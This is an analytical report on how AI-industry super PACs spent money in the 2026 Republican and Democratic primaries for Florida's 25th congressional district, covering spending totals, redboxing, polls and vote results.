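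The network may also have been looking for Republicans it could persuade. On 17 July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Backing a candidate with no settled position would fit that strategy, but the timing alone doesn't show that the network chose Singer for this reason.

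### Dan Franzese and George Moraitis

Franzese entered the race promising to help Trump curb inflation, lower energy costs, cut taxes and crack down on illegal immigration, according to Dan Franzese for Congress' *Trump-backed conservative Dan Franzese launches 'America First' bid*. Of these, only energy costs have an obvious link to AI, because data centers use so much electricity, but Franzese did not make that link in his announcement.

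Singer's campaign did not accuse Franzese of being soft on AI companies either. Its July memo attacked him over unpaid taxes, a federal fine and his alleged support for "woke green energy" investment policies. Public First's Republican super PAC later spent about $740,000 against him, which none of his known statements about AI explains.

Moraitis, the former state representative, appears to have made no public statement on AI during the campaign. This matters less in his case, because neither network supported or opposed him. A Republican voter who cared about AI and looked only at the candidates' statements would have had little reason to prefer Singer to Moraitis, or either of them to Franzese.

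### Oliver Larkin

Larkin proposed a "Big Tech Dividend" that would make advertisers pay people for using their personal data to target them, according to *Economic Justice*, a page that his campaign, Oliver for Congress, had online by April 2026. To protect free speech online, he also wanted to regulate large social media companies as public utilities.

Both plans would regulate some of the country's largest technology companies much more heavily, but it is doubtful that either would cover AI. AI developers train their models on personal data, but Larkin's dividend, as he described it, covers only advertising. Neither plan addresses the safety of AI models or preemption.

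In his 2025 survey, Larkin argued that Congress needed "technologically adept" members and cited his experience with data privacy and Big Tech in political campaigns. Oliver for Congress' *Meet Oliver* credits him with a decade of work on such issues, but the policy summary on the same page does not mention AI. In an interview for Jejune Magazine's *Our Favorite Progressive Candidates in 2026*, he criticized the growing fortunes of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos but did not propose any rules for AI. AI did not come up in The New Arab's *Meet Oliver Larkin, a progressive congressional candidate* (2026), published two months before the primary.

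Larkin named Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the politicians he admired, though his allies' views on AI do not establish his own. On 24 June 2026, Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction and expansion of data centers until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, and Sanders leads the Senate version, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Rashida Tlaib, who later headlined a rally for Larkin, is among the sponsors listed in U.S. Congress' *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*.

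Larkin may well have supported the bill, but he does not seem to have said so. Electricity prices would have given him a natural opportunity to raise the subject. On Oliver for Congress' *Environment & Infrastructure* page, he attacked the utility Florida Power & Light for a record rate increase and for helping to fund his opponent's campaign, but he did not mention data centers, even in the version online in September, after the primary.

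Larkin did bring up AI once Think Big started spending for Moskowitz. In Oliver for Congress' *Larkin Campaign Hits 1 MILLION in Grassroots Fundraising* (2026), a press release issued five days before the primary, he complained that "AI billionaires" were trying to save his opponent. He objected to who was paying for the ads, and the release contains no proposal for regulating AI.

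## The Republican primary: spending for Scott Singer and against Dan Franzese

Defending Our Values began spending in the Florida race on 22 July 2026 and had reported nearly $1.5 million by 4 August. Singer won the Republican primary on 18 August with 31.4 percent of the vote. George Moraitis came second, 1,512 votes behind, and Dan Franzese, the only candidate the super PAC spent money against, came third.

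### The PAC picks its candidates

A few days before the spending, Public First Action had announced a $15 million project aimed at Republicans. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, the project opened with more than $7 million in advertising that featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. The group presented the project as support for lawmakers who had already backed safeguards for AI, but Singer had no record of doing so.

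Singer's name came out on 21 July in a Fox News Digital story, which the South Dakota radio station KOTA republished as *Two House races take center stage* (2026). A person familiar with the super PAC's plans told Fox that it would back Singer in Florida and Rhett Marques in Alabama's 2nd district. The person said the group believed both men would be among the strongest advocates in Congress for taking on Big Tech, protecting children online and keeping the United States ahead of China in AI, and that it saw the two seats as important to keeping the Republican majority in the House.

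The second reason is easy to believe because forecasters rated Florida's 25th a toss-up. The first is harder to check because it came from an unnamed source with an interest in making the choice look principled, and Singer had said almost nothing in public about any of the three subjects.

Marques already had endorsements from President Trump and Senator Katie Britt of Alabama. Singer had the support of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and some other Republicans, but Trump did not endorse him until 1 September, two weeks after the primary, according to WLRN's *Trump endorses Republican candidate Scott Singer in competitive congressional race* (2026). The super PAC was therefore taking more of a risk in Florida. Its money was meant to get Singer through a crowded primary and make him better known before November.

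Fox reported that Marques and Singer were the first candidates to benefit from the new $15 million effort, which fits the records. The same story called the spending on them the super PAC's "first campaign investments", which is wrong if it means the first money the committee ever spent on candidates. Defending Our Values PAC had already supported Carlos De La Cruz in a Texas House race and Celeste Maloy in Utah. A filing from 24 May shows that it was still paying for mailers that week through SI Strategies, a Kentucky firm, and by 3 June it had paid out $4.87 million in 2026.

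It is less clear how much of the $15 million the super PAC itself handled. Fox attributed the whole effort to the super PAC, Defending Our Values, while the Examiner attributed it to Public First Action, the nonprofit above the super PAC. Transformer puts the super PAC's total spending at $7.77 million by 30 September, so it spent only about $2.9 million after 3 June, a fifth of the announced sum. More than half of that $2.9 million went to Florida's 25th district.

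### Two weeks of spending

Defending Our Values PAC spent much less on its first Florida mailer, which cost $23,873.40, than on advertising in Alabama. On the evening of 24 July, two minutes before it reported the mailer, the committee reported spending $148,575 on television advertising and $80,000 on digital advertising for Marques, all through a Virginia firm called Total Video Placements.

Spending in Florida soon caught up. The table shows three of the committee's reports on the race. The last column gives the committee's running total for the primary, including payments from other reports.

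| Report filed | For Singer | Against Franzese | Medium and payee | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | $23,873.40 | none | Mailers, Cattle Gap Communications | $23,873.40 |
| 27 July | $4,390.20 | $4,390.20 | Mailers, Cattle Gap Communications | $32,653.80 |
| 5 August | $12,294.80 | $12,294.80 | Mailers, Cattle Gap Communications | $1,538,752.03 |

The running total rose by about $1.5 million between the second and third reports. Most of the increase came before 4 August, when Transformer's *FL House District 25* listed $764,854 spent for Singer and $715,675 against Franzese. The committee therefore reported around $1.45 million in eight days, after spending less than $33,000 in its first week.

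The three reports in the table account for $57,243.40, all of it for mailers from Cattle Gap and under 4 percent of what Defending Our Values PAC eventually spent on the race. Most of the rest probably went to television or digital advertising. The mailing the committee reported on 5 August cost $24,589.60, counting both halves. At that price, it would have needed 59 mailings in a little over a week to spend $1.45 million. According to the Alabama filing, the committee was buying television and digital ads elsewhere at the time.

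Spending slowed after 4 August. Transformer's final totals are $857,426 for Singer, up about $93,000, and $740,265 against Franzese, up about $25,000. The increase against Franzese is within a dollar of two payments of $12,294.80, so the committee seems to have ended its campaign against him with two more mailers.

The totals for Singer and against Franzese, about $800,000 each, are not good evidence of two separate campaigns, one positive and one negative. The committee apparently divided the cost of its joint mailers evenly between the two men. If it did the same with its larger ads, much of the money "for" Singer and "against" Franzese paid for the same material. The totals on 4 August differed by only $49,179, and nearly half of that gap came from the first mailer, which the committee charged entirely to Singer.

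### What the ads were about

The filings do not show whether any of these ads mentioned AI, and evidence from other races points both ways.

The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most ads from AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI. It connected this to polls in which a majority of voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers near their homes. In one Texas race, American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, had spent about $747,000 supporting a candidate named Gober by late February, nearly half of all advertising spending for him in that primary.

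But skeptical voters are a problem mainly for a group that wants light rules. A group that wants stronger rules might gain by raising the subject, which Public First Action did in its child-safety ad for Donalds. The super PAC could easily have written a similar ad for Singer from its stated reasons for choosing him.

On the other hand, Singer's campaign had published a list of what it wanted voters to hear, and AI was not on it.

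### The Singer memo

The list was in the 15 July memo, which Singer's campaign addressed to "Interested Parties". In it, the campaign set out its messages about government fraud, taxes and deportation, as well as who should receive them and how.

For Singer, it asked for mail and text messages across the whole district, along with digital and streaming ads. The audience was "2-of-4, 3-of-4, and 4-of-4 Republican primary voters", meaning people who voted in at least two of the last four Republican primaries. The campaign also linked to a video and a photo library that an outside group could use to make an ad.

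In the part about Franzese, Scott Singer for Congress ranked areas of the district by priority, with "West Palm Beach County" (presumably Palm Beach County) first and Broward and Miami-Dade second. That part's heading refers to "Positive Information on Franzese", but its text calls him a hypocrite. Somebody most likely copied the heading from the part about Singer and forgot to change "positive" to "negative".

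Political consultants call this practice "redboxing", because campaigns often put a red box around such material on their websites. Campaigns aren't allowed to tell a super PAC privately what ads to run, so they publish their wishes where the super PAC can find them. An August NOTUS report, *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races*, found that more than a dozen Democratic candidates in close races were doing it. Two of them, Kathy Castor in the 14th district and Pia Dandiya in the 22nd, were running in other redrawn Florida districts. Both parties' House campaign committees had similar pages. NOTUS described Singer as its example of a Republican candidate who used the practice.

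Singer's memo was also unusually hard to find. His campaign put the link inside the image of a thin line at the bottom of its website, where, as NOTUS pointed out, an ordinary visitor was less likely to notice it. Other campaigns tend to use a vague label such as "Media Kit". Singer's memo was still online on 24 August, six days after the primary.

### Whether redboxing is coordination

Under FEC regulations, an ad counts as coordinated only if it meets three tests, which cover who paid for it, its content, and how the spender and the campaign dealt with each other. Ads that a super PAC buys to urge a candidate's election or defeat meet the first two almost automatically, so disputes are nearly always about the third.

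With the first Singer mailer, the treasurer of Defending Our Values PAC signed a certification that rules out, among other things, spending "at the request or suggestion of" a candidate. A memo describing how voters "need to receive" information looks a lot like a request in the ordinary sense of the word.

The FEC has taken a narrower view, deciding that requests on a public website available to a general audience do not count as illegal coordination. One argument for this rule is that a campaign has to be able to publish its positions and cannot stop a super PAC from reading them. Without a rule like this, a super PAC might break the law by repeating a line from a candidate's speech.

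Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favors stricter campaign finance rules, told NOTUS that the law contains no explicit exception for requests made in public. Ghosh, a former FEC enforcement attorney, thinks redboxing defeats the purpose of requiring independence. Sean Cooksey, a former Republican commissioner, called the center's position "pearl-clutching" and defended redboxing as legal and free speech. In 2022, Cooksey and the other commissioners dismissed a complaint from the center that accused a campaign and a super PAC of coordinating through social media.

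Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, made the broader case against the practice in The Intercept in 2021. He accepted that two sides can be technically independent but argued that they are "essentially coordinating" if they build a strategy from the same data. On this view, a politician will feel just as grateful to a super PAC that followed a public memo as to one that took instructions by phone.

Cooksey is probably right about how the FEC would apply its rules, but Lessig has the stronger argument about the purpose of those rules. A memo that specifies the message, the medium and the voters weakens the reasoning in *Buckley* that an independent ad is worth less to the candidate.

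The hidden link makes Singer's case a little harder than most. Anyone could open the page, which supports the claim that it was public. But the FEC's rule depends on a general audience, and it is hard to see why a campaign would hide a message to the general public behind a decorative line. The commissioners could not settle the question because they lacked a quorum. NOTUS mentioned no complaint about the memo and quoted no reply from Singer's campaign.

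### Did the PAC follow the memo?

Some of Defending Our Values' activity closely matched the memo. The campaign asked for mail, and the super PAC's first reported spending, a week later, was on mail. The memo attacked only one of Singer's four opponents, and the super PAC attacked the same one.

The use of mail is weak evidence that the super PAC followed the memo, because any group that wants to reach reliable primary voters is likely to send them mail. The timing is ambiguous. A week is long enough to print a mailer, but if the group was ready to name its candidates on 21 July, it had probably chosen them before the 15th. The shared target is better evidence, because Moraitis would also have been a reasonable choice, but the super PAC could have picked Franzese from its own research.

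The text of the ads would be a much stronger test, because matches in specific wording are hard to explain as chance. NOTUS gave examples from other states. In Texas, James Talarico's Senate campaign used its website to ask for messages about insulin costs, Canadian drugs and "puppet politicians", and a super PAC then ran an ad containing all three. In New Hampshire, a super PAC's ad for Maura Sullivan repeated the phrase "new generation of leadership" from her page.

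Shared themes would be weaker evidence. Crime and taxes were the usual subjects of Republican House ads in 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, and immigration came up in 37.7 percent of pro-Republican advertising in Senate races. A mailer saying that Singer cut taxes and would deport criminals could have come from almost any Republican consultant. A more specific claim, such as Franzese's alleged federal fine of nearly $20,000, would be stronger evidence.

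The memo alone shows that Singer's campaign wanted outside help and had views on how the money should be spent, but not that Defending Our Values read the memo, followed it or broke the law.

### The attacks on Franzese

Besides its charges about unpaid taxes, a federal fine and "woke green energy" investments, the memo accused Franzese of having just moved from New York. It linked to a website called dishonestdan.com as support.

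The claim about New York is the weakest. Franzese had run for Congress in Florida in 2022 and 2024, so he was not new to the state's politics by the summer of 2026. It was also an odd claim for Singer to make, because as mayor of Boca Raton he had spent nearly $100,000 of city money on ads in New York City that urged businesses and unhappy residents to move to Boca Raton. The ads ran after Zohran Mamdani, a socialist, won the primary in New York City. On 7 August, the Washington Examiner's *A Florida House candidate used taxpayer money to invite people to leave* (2026) pointed out that Singer was now criticizing Franzese for doing what the ads had recommended.

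Franzese's promise to lower energy costs appears to conflict with the charge about energy but does not disprove it, since a businessman's past investment policies can differ from his promises as a candidate. Voters could in principle have checked the charges about the taxes and the fine against records, but the memo cited no documents for them.

Singer was also vulnerable in a Republican primary. In 2022, the chairman of the Palm Beach County Republican Party accused him of endorsing a Democrat, Andy Thomson, over the Republican in a state house race, and said this amounted to "endorsing open borders". Singer replied that he had never endorsed Thomson and had only said that Thomson knew the community and had served the city well (*Scott Singer Denies Endorsing a Democrat Over a Republican*, The Floridian). This history may help explain why his memo emphasized Trump and deportation so heavily.

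The candidates had been arguing for weeks before the outside spending began. All five had a heated debate at a state party event on 27 June, according to WPLG's *Republican primary* (2026), and they faced each other again in early August in WJNO's *Congressional District 25's Five Republican Candidates Face Off* (2026). The super PAC's ads were therefore only one of several ways voters could hear about Franzese.

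### The result

Singer won with less than a third of the vote, since Florida has no runoff and a plurality is enough. The table gives the official results from the Florida Department of State's *2026 Primary Election* (2026). The last column is the district total minus the Broward votes, which leaves the votes from the parts of Palm Beach and Miami-Dade counties in the district.

| Candidate | Votes | Share | Broward | Palm Beach and Miami-Dade |
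|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Singer | 11,896 | 31.4% | 3,971 (25.5%) | 7,925 (35.5%) |
| George Moraitis | 10,384 | 27.4% | 5,854 (37.5%) | 4,530 (20.3%) |
| Dan Franzese | 9,711 | 25.6% | 3,479 (22.3%) | 6,232 (28.0%) |
| Joe Kaufman | 4,701 | 12.4% | 1,764 (11.3%) | 2,937 (13.2%) |
| Raven Harrison | 1,193 | 3.1% | 522 (3.3%) | 671 (3.0%) |

The margin of 1,512 votes was 4 percent of the 37,885 cast. If 757 people had voted for Moraitis instead of Singer, Moraitis would have won.

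Defending Our Values spent a total of $1,597,691 on the race, or about $134 for each vote Singer received and $42 for each vote cast in the Republican primary. The money it reported as support for Singer came to $72 per Singer vote. The committee had spent $1.54 million on the primary by 5 August, so its primary spending was at least $129 per Singer vote, even if all later spending went to the general election.

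The spending was heavy for such a small electorate, but these figures don't measure the cost of winning a vote, because many of Singer's voters would have chosen him anyway. He was a three-term mayor of a city in the district, and his campaign had more money than his rivals' before the super PAC entered the race. It brought in $1,346,863 in the first quarter of 2026, including a $424,010 loan from Singer himself (Manjarres, 2026, *Scott Singer Raises Whopping $1.3 Million, Hopes to Challenge Rep. Jared Moskowitz*). By 30 June, his total receipts had passed $1.99 million, the most of any Republican in the race.

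The super PAC's money still came to nearly three-quarters of the $2.2 million that Singer's campaign had raised or borrowed by August, and it was more than any of his rivals had.

### Why Franzese and not Moraitis

Spending against a candidate, as the Public First network did with Franzese, was unusual for the network. Citation Needed counts $838,300 in such spending nationwide, about 4 percent of the network's $23.3 million in recorded spending. About 88 percent of the $838,300 went against Franzese, and the rest went against Briscoe Cain, a Republican in Texas.

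When it had to choose a target in July, the super PAC had several reasons to worry about Franzese, based on the information then available. Moraitis looks like the more obvious target in hindsight because he came closest to winning.

Franzese's loan to his own campaign made him the best-funded of Singer's rivals, with about $1.5 million to Moraitis's $900,000. A candidate who pays for his own campaign can add more money at any time, which makes his spending in the last weeks hard for opponents to predict.

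A poll from May suggested another reason to spend against Franzese. McLaughlin and Associates surveyed 300 likely primary voters for Franzese, and Manjarres (2026) published the results in *Dan Franzese Enters GOP Congressional Primary Against Moskowitz With Momentum*. Without Franzese on the ballot, Singer led Moraitis by 16 percent to 13. With Franzese included, Moraitis led Singer by a point, Kaufman had 11 percent and Franzese had 9. Taken at face value, the poll shows that Franzese's entry took more support from Singer than from Moraitis, so driving voters away from Franzese might have brought some of them back to Singer.

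A single poll is weak evidence for this. Franzese's campaign commissioned it, and its sample of 300 has a margin of error of 4 to 6 points, larger than any of the gaps between the leading candidates. It also placed Franzese fourth, which by itself would have been a reason to ignore him.

The geography of the result also supports the idea. Moraitis won Broward by almost 1,900 votes but was a distant third outside it, where Franzese was Singer's closest rival. Singer and Franzese were evidently competing for the same territory in the north of the district, where Singer had been mayor and some voters knew Franzese from his campaigns against Lois Frankel. The memo fits this pattern, since it made Palm Beach County the first priority for messages about Franzese. A strategist who knew the area could have foreseen the pattern in July.

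Attacking Franzese still carried a risk because the race had five candidates. Some voters who turned away from Franzese because of the ads may have gone to Moraitis rather than Singer, particularly in Broward, where Moraitis was strongest. The super PAC could have avoided this risk by spending the same money on purely positive ads for Singer.

Franzese had no known position on AI that would explain the spending against him. The person who described the super PAC's plans to Fox gave reasons for supporting Singer but none for opposing anyone else.

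## The Democratic primary: Think Big's support for Jared Moskowitz

Leading the Future entered the race about two weeks after its rival and spent much less. Its Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spent $309,574 supporting Jared Moskowitz, about a fifth of what Defending Our Values spent on the Republican primary. Moskowitz beat Oliver Larkin by 27 points on 18 August.

### A socialist challenger

Larkin, a 34-year-old union organizer from Fort Lauderdale, ran well to the left of Moskowitz. He supported Medicare for All, a $25 minimum wage and an end to military aid to Israel, and he called himself an anti-Zionist. The Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the country's largest socialist organization, endorsed him, its first endorsement of a congressional candidate in Florida. Moskowitz ran as a Democrat who works with Republicans. Axios' *Tuesday's primary* (2026) described the contest as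 a test between the "pro-Israel establishment" and the "anti-Zionist progressive left", without mentioning AI in that description.

Larkin argued in an interview for *A Democratic Socialist Aims to Oust a Top AIPAC Beneficiary in Florida* (Sledge, 2026) that Florida Democrats had tried moving to the right and had lost anyway. He thought an openly left-wing candidate could energize the party's base and also win over independents who saw politics as broken. The primary could test only whether such a candidate would energize the base, because Florida lets only registered Democrats vote in a Democratic primary.

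Moskowitz refused to debate Larkin or sit for a joint interview with the Sun Sentinel, a local newspaper. He told an interviewer that he would not "platform" Larkin and claimed Larkin was running against him solely because of his religion. The newspaper called that claim "demonstrably false", according to WLRN's *Rep. Moskowitz fends off progressive challenger in FL-25 Democratic primary contest*.

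### Why the race looked close

DSA candidates had already won Democratic primaries in Michigan, Colorado, New York and Pennsylvania that summer, so an upset in Florida was plausible. The campaigns' polls differed on how likely it was.

| Pollster | Date | Released by or for | Likely voters | Moskowitz | Larkin | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Strategic Politics (old 23rd district) | Published 12 March | Larkin | 491 | 45% | 11% | 44% |
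| Beacon Insights | 13–14 May | Moskowitz | 426 | 49% | 12% | 39% |
| Beacon Insights | 25–26 June | Moskowitz | 728 | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Beacon Insights | 22 July | Moskowitz | 532 | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| Center for Strategic Politics | 5 August | Larkin | 403 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Official result | 18 August | | | 63.5% | 36.5% | |

Larkin's campaign identified Beacon Insights as Moskowitz's pollster in a July press release, *Moskowitz's Own Poll Shows Him on the Brink* (Oliver for Congress, 2026).

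Both campaigns' last polls were far from the result. Excluding undecided voters, Moskowitz led by 47 points in Beacon's July poll and by 3 points in the August one. He won by 27, so the July poll overstated his margin by about 20 points and the August poll understated it by about 24. A late rise for Larkin in the two weeks between the polls could explain some of the difference, but campaigns also choose which polls to publish.

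Oliver for Congress' *Oliver Larkin in Virtual Tie Against Rep.Moskowitz just 12 days until Election* (2026) emphasized Larkin's 41 to 31 lead in the August poll among people who had not yet voted. But Moskowitz led overall, so he must have been far ahead among those who had. If all of the early voters named a candidate, the published percentages imply that they made up about a fifth of the sample and favored Moskowitz by well over two to one. Early voters may differ from later ones, but they were the only respondents who had actually cast ballots, and their split was much closer to the final result than the poll's headline figures were.

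The local news site BocaNewsNow compared Larkin's 38 percent with his 7 percent in a May poll by another of his pollsters (Colton (2026), in *Super PACs Pour Money Into Frankel, Moskowitz Re-Election Campaigns*). The comparison exaggerates his rise because the May poll also included Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who came first with 36 percent and later ran in a different district.

In the March poll, the pollster first asked people how they would vote, then read them positive information about both candidates, and Larkin went from 34 points behind to 13 points ahead. Negative information about both then increased his lead to 19. His campaign presented these figures as a sign of momentum in Oliver for Congress' *Poll Shows Larkin Taking Lead on Moskowitz in FL-23 Primary* (2026), but they are better read as a test of messages, because no real electorate hears the same amount about each candidate.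 They do suggest that many Democrats didn't know Larkin and might like him if they did, so it would be valuable for Moskowitz's side to reach them first.

Larkin also argued that he was the stronger candidate for November. In early May, Beacon had Moskowitz ahead of Scott Singer by 10 points, while a separate poll that week had Larkin ahead of Singer by 12. A 2-point difference between two pollsters with different samples is no evidence that Larkin would have done better. Larkin also had a bigger lead over George Moraitis than Moskowitz did, 9 points to 1, but that comparison has the same problem.

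### What Think Big bought

Think Big began spending on the race in the first week of August. Transformer's page on the race listed no spending by the group on 4 August. Three days later, Larkin's campaign complained of $300,000 in new spending by an AI super PAC "this week". On 11 August, Colton reported that Think Big had spent over $300,000 on digital ads, ad production and text messages.

Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists final spending of $309,574 for Moskowitz as of 1 December and nothing against Larkin. Think Big therefore spent less than $10,000 of the total after 11 August. It made one concentrated purchase about two weeks before the primary, when some Democrats had already voted.

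Neither Colton nor Larkin's campaign described the content of the ads, but the ads probably didn't mention AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that AI super PACs' ads often left AI out. For example, Think Big told Utah voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. An ad for Moskowitz could easily have been about Trump or the cost of living.

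FEC reports would not settle the question. In a 21 August report on a Massachusetts race, for example, Think Big listed $195,000 for "digital advertising" and a $56,755.92 "media placement fee", both paid to Lantern Production Consultants LLC in Sparks, Nevada.

The public may also learn little from the payee's name. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint in which Campaign Legal Center accused Think Big of paying virtually all of its money to a single company set up shortly after the super PAC. The center argued that the company did not appear to be a genuine vendor dealing with Think Big at arm's length. Lantern is presumably that company. If the center is right, the public can't see which firms made the ads, placed them or sent the texts. This is still an allegation, and the FEC had no quorum to rule on it.

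### Why Leading the Future chose Moskowitz

Leading the Future does not appear to have given a public reason for supporting Moskowitz. He was not among the three Democrats it endorsed in May, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). Those three, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, had all called for some regulation of AI. The network evidently did not require its candidates to oppose regulation, so its support for Moskowitz is weak evidence of his views. He had also taken no clear public position on preemption that would explain the choice.

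By December, Think Big had supported 16 Democrats, spending an average of about $665,000 on each. Moskowitz ranked twelfth by amount. He and four others, Jeremy Moss, Hoyle, Yvette Clarke and Marilyn Strickland, each received between $288,000 and $310,000 in support. These similar amounts look like a standard package for candidates the network wanted to help without making their races a priority. By comparison, Think Big spent $8.16 million against Alex Bores in New York.

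Moskowitz was an attractive candidate to support because he was a sitting congressman with a large lead in his own polls, and his opponent wanted much heavier regulation of technology companies. Leading the Future may have hoped to protect him from an upset, to earn goodwill from a likely winner, or both.

### The campaign to make Democrats refuse the money

Other Democrats had already faced pressure over Leading the Future's support. On 15 April, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, and 13 other organizations wrote to five House Democrats endorsed by the network, asking them to disavow the endorsement. The five were Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The signers included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth and several groups concerned with children's online safety.

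They described Leading the Future as funded by "Donald Trump's biggest backers" and accused it of undermining Democrats. They also argued that preemption would remove state protections for children, creators and consumers while concentrating authority over AI in Trump's hands.

The second argument depends on which version of preemption Congress might pass. It fits the broad ban the Senate rejected in 2025 better than the narrower Obernolte-Trahan draft, which came out two months after the letter. The first argument does not depend on the details of any bill and was probably more awkward for a Democrat in a primary.

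Leading the Future does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. By December, Think Big had spent money on only one of the five members, Clarke. That doesn't necessarily mean the other four disavowed the network, since it may never have planned to buy ads for them.

Moskowitz was not one of the five, and Think Big did not spend on him until almost four months later. But the letter shows that Larkin could have raised the objection well before August.

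### The other money behind Moskowitz

New Democrat Majority, a PAC linked to the New Democrat Coalition of centrist and pro-business House Democrats, spent $250,000 on ads for Moskowitz at about the same time as Think Big, according to Colton. Larkin's campaign put that week's "Wall Street" spending at $350,000 but did not name the groups, so the source of the other $100,000 is unclear.

Pro-Israel donors mostly gave directly to Moskowitz's campaign rather than through super PACs. Sledge reported that Moskowitz had drawn heavy support from donors associated with the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the best-known pro-Israel lobbying group. These contributions are limited in size and count toward the campaign's own fundraising total, so they can't simply be added to the super PACs' spending.

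The campaigns' finances put Think Big's contribution in proportion.

| Money in the Democratic primary | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised by Moskowitz's campaign by 29 July | $2,998,428 |
| Still in his campaign's bank account | $1,882,634 |
| Raised by Larkin's campaign by 29 July | $689,403 |
| Still in his campaign's bank account | $169,741 |
| Think Big for Moskowitz | $309,574 |
| New Democrat Majority for Moskowitz | $250,000 |

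Moskowitz had six times as much cash on hand as Think Big was about to spend supporting him. He could have paid for the same ads himself, but that would have left him less for the general election. Think Big's planned spending was also nearly twice what Larkin's campaign had on hand.

This combination of backers was common in 2026. The Nation (2026) reported in July that groups representing AI, cryptocurrency and pro-Israel donors had repeatedly supported centrists against progressives in Democratic primaries. By then, the three interests had spent more than $180 million on the year's elections. In Lois Frankel's neighboring district, the cryptocurrency super PAC Protect Progress spent more than $50,000 on mailers.

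### How Larkin used the donors

Larkin made Moskowitz's donors a central theme, but added AI money to it late. In a television and digital ad, he accused politicians like Moskowitz of selling voters out "just to cash a campaign check from Elon Musk's corporate PAC", according to WLRN's *Democrat Oliver Larkin blasts Rep. Jared Moskowitz's as 'DeSantis Democrat'*. The ad also included a recording of Moskowitz calling himself a "twice-appointed Ron DeSantis Democrat". The lines WLRN quoted did not mention Leading the Future or AI policy.

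AIPAC was the more frequent target. In an August poll by Larkin's pollster, 43 percent of voters said AIPAC's support would make them less likely to vote for a candidate, and 15 percent said more likely. The campaign published no similar figure for AI companies.

After Think Big started spending, Larkin began attacking it too. His campaign's 7 August release criticized "$650K in AI & Wall Street Dark Money". He presented the spending as proof that powerful donors were afraid of him. The size of Think Big's purchase is weak evidence for that, because the group spent similar sums on several other Democrats.

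"Dark money" is also a poor description of Think Big, though it fits Public First Action much better. Think Big had raised $25 million by mid-October, and Transformer traces $24.5 million of it to Leading the Future, whose main donors are on the public record.

The attack may have helped Larkin raise money. His campaign reported a record $150,000 in the week Think Big entered, which brought its total to $800,000 from 16,627 donors, or about $48 each. But he was also publicizing a poll that had him only 2 points behind, which gave supporters a good reason to donate regardless of their views on AI.

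### The result

Moskowitz won 28,330 votes and Larkin 16,301. With the same turnout, Larkin would have needed 6,015 of Moskowitz's voters, more than one in five, to win. In the Republican primary, 757 switched votes would have changed the winner.

Think Big's spending is very unlikely to have decided the primary. The group would have had to change one vote for every $51 it spent, in two weeks, and its ads could not affect people who had already voted. If the ads only brought out Moskowitz supporters who would otherwise have stayed home, they would have had to bring out over 12,000 of them, or 42 percent of his total vote.

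Larkin's August poll is the best evidence that the outside money helped Moskowitz, but a simpler explanation for its result is that it sampled too many Larkin supporters. If the poll was accurate, the race went from a near tie to a 27-point Moskowitz win in the two weeks when the outside groups were spending. Larkin's 38 percent in the poll is close to the 36.5 percent he received, which would fit with nearly all of the undecided voters choosing Moskowitz. But undecided voters rarely move so uniformly, and the early voters in the poll already favored Moskowitz heavily. Even if there was a late swing, Think Big was only one of several possible causes, alongside New Democrat Majority and Moskowitz's own much larger campaign.

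Jewish Insider's *Florida voters reject political extremes* (2026) attributed the result to an electorate it described as older, moderate and notably Jewish. It noted that another DSA candidate, Elijah Manley, won just 13 percent against Wasserman Schultz the same night. The explanation is plausible for this district but not for Florida Democrats as a whole. Angie Nixon, a DSA member, easily won the statewide Senate primary even though her opponent, Alex Vindman, had raised more than 16 times as much, according to PBS's *Progressive scores upset victory in Florida and other takeaways from Tuesday's elections*.

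Larkin called Moskowitz to concede and promised to help Democrats hold the seat in November.

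## The general election between the two backed candidates

After the primaries on 18 August, the candidates backed by the two AI networks were opponents for the first time. Because Florida's primaries are closed, the networks had until then been advertising to different voters in separate contests. In November, all of the district's voters, including its many independents, could choose between the two men.

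Neither network spent a significant amount on the general election, and neither paid for attacks on the other's candidate at any point in the year.

### Five to one

Defending Our Values spent about five times as much on the Republican primary as Think Big spent on the Democratic one. That ratio is a poor measure of Singer's advantage going into the general election.

| | Defending Our Values | Think Big |
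|---|---|---|
| Total spent on the race | $1,597,691 | $309,574 |
| Supporting the eventual nominee | $857,426 | $309,574 |
| Opposing one of his primary rivals | $740,265 | none |
| Votes cast in that primary | 37,885 | 44,631 |
| Total spending per vote cast | $42 | $7 |

Nearly half of the money on Singer's side went to opposing Dan Franzese, who was not on the November ballot. The ratio falls to 2.8 to one when only spending in support of the nominees is counted. That figure is approximate, because Defending Our Values seems to have split the cost of some ads evenly between praising Singer and attacking Franzese.

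The comparison also leaves out the candidates' own fundraising. By 29 July, Moskowitz had raised $3 million and Singer $2 million, according to Ballotpedia. Adding each network's spending in support of its candidate puts Moskowitz ahead, by about $3.3 million to $2.9 million. Including the spending against Franzese raises Singer's total to $3.6 million and puts him ahead. Much of this money had already been spent by September.

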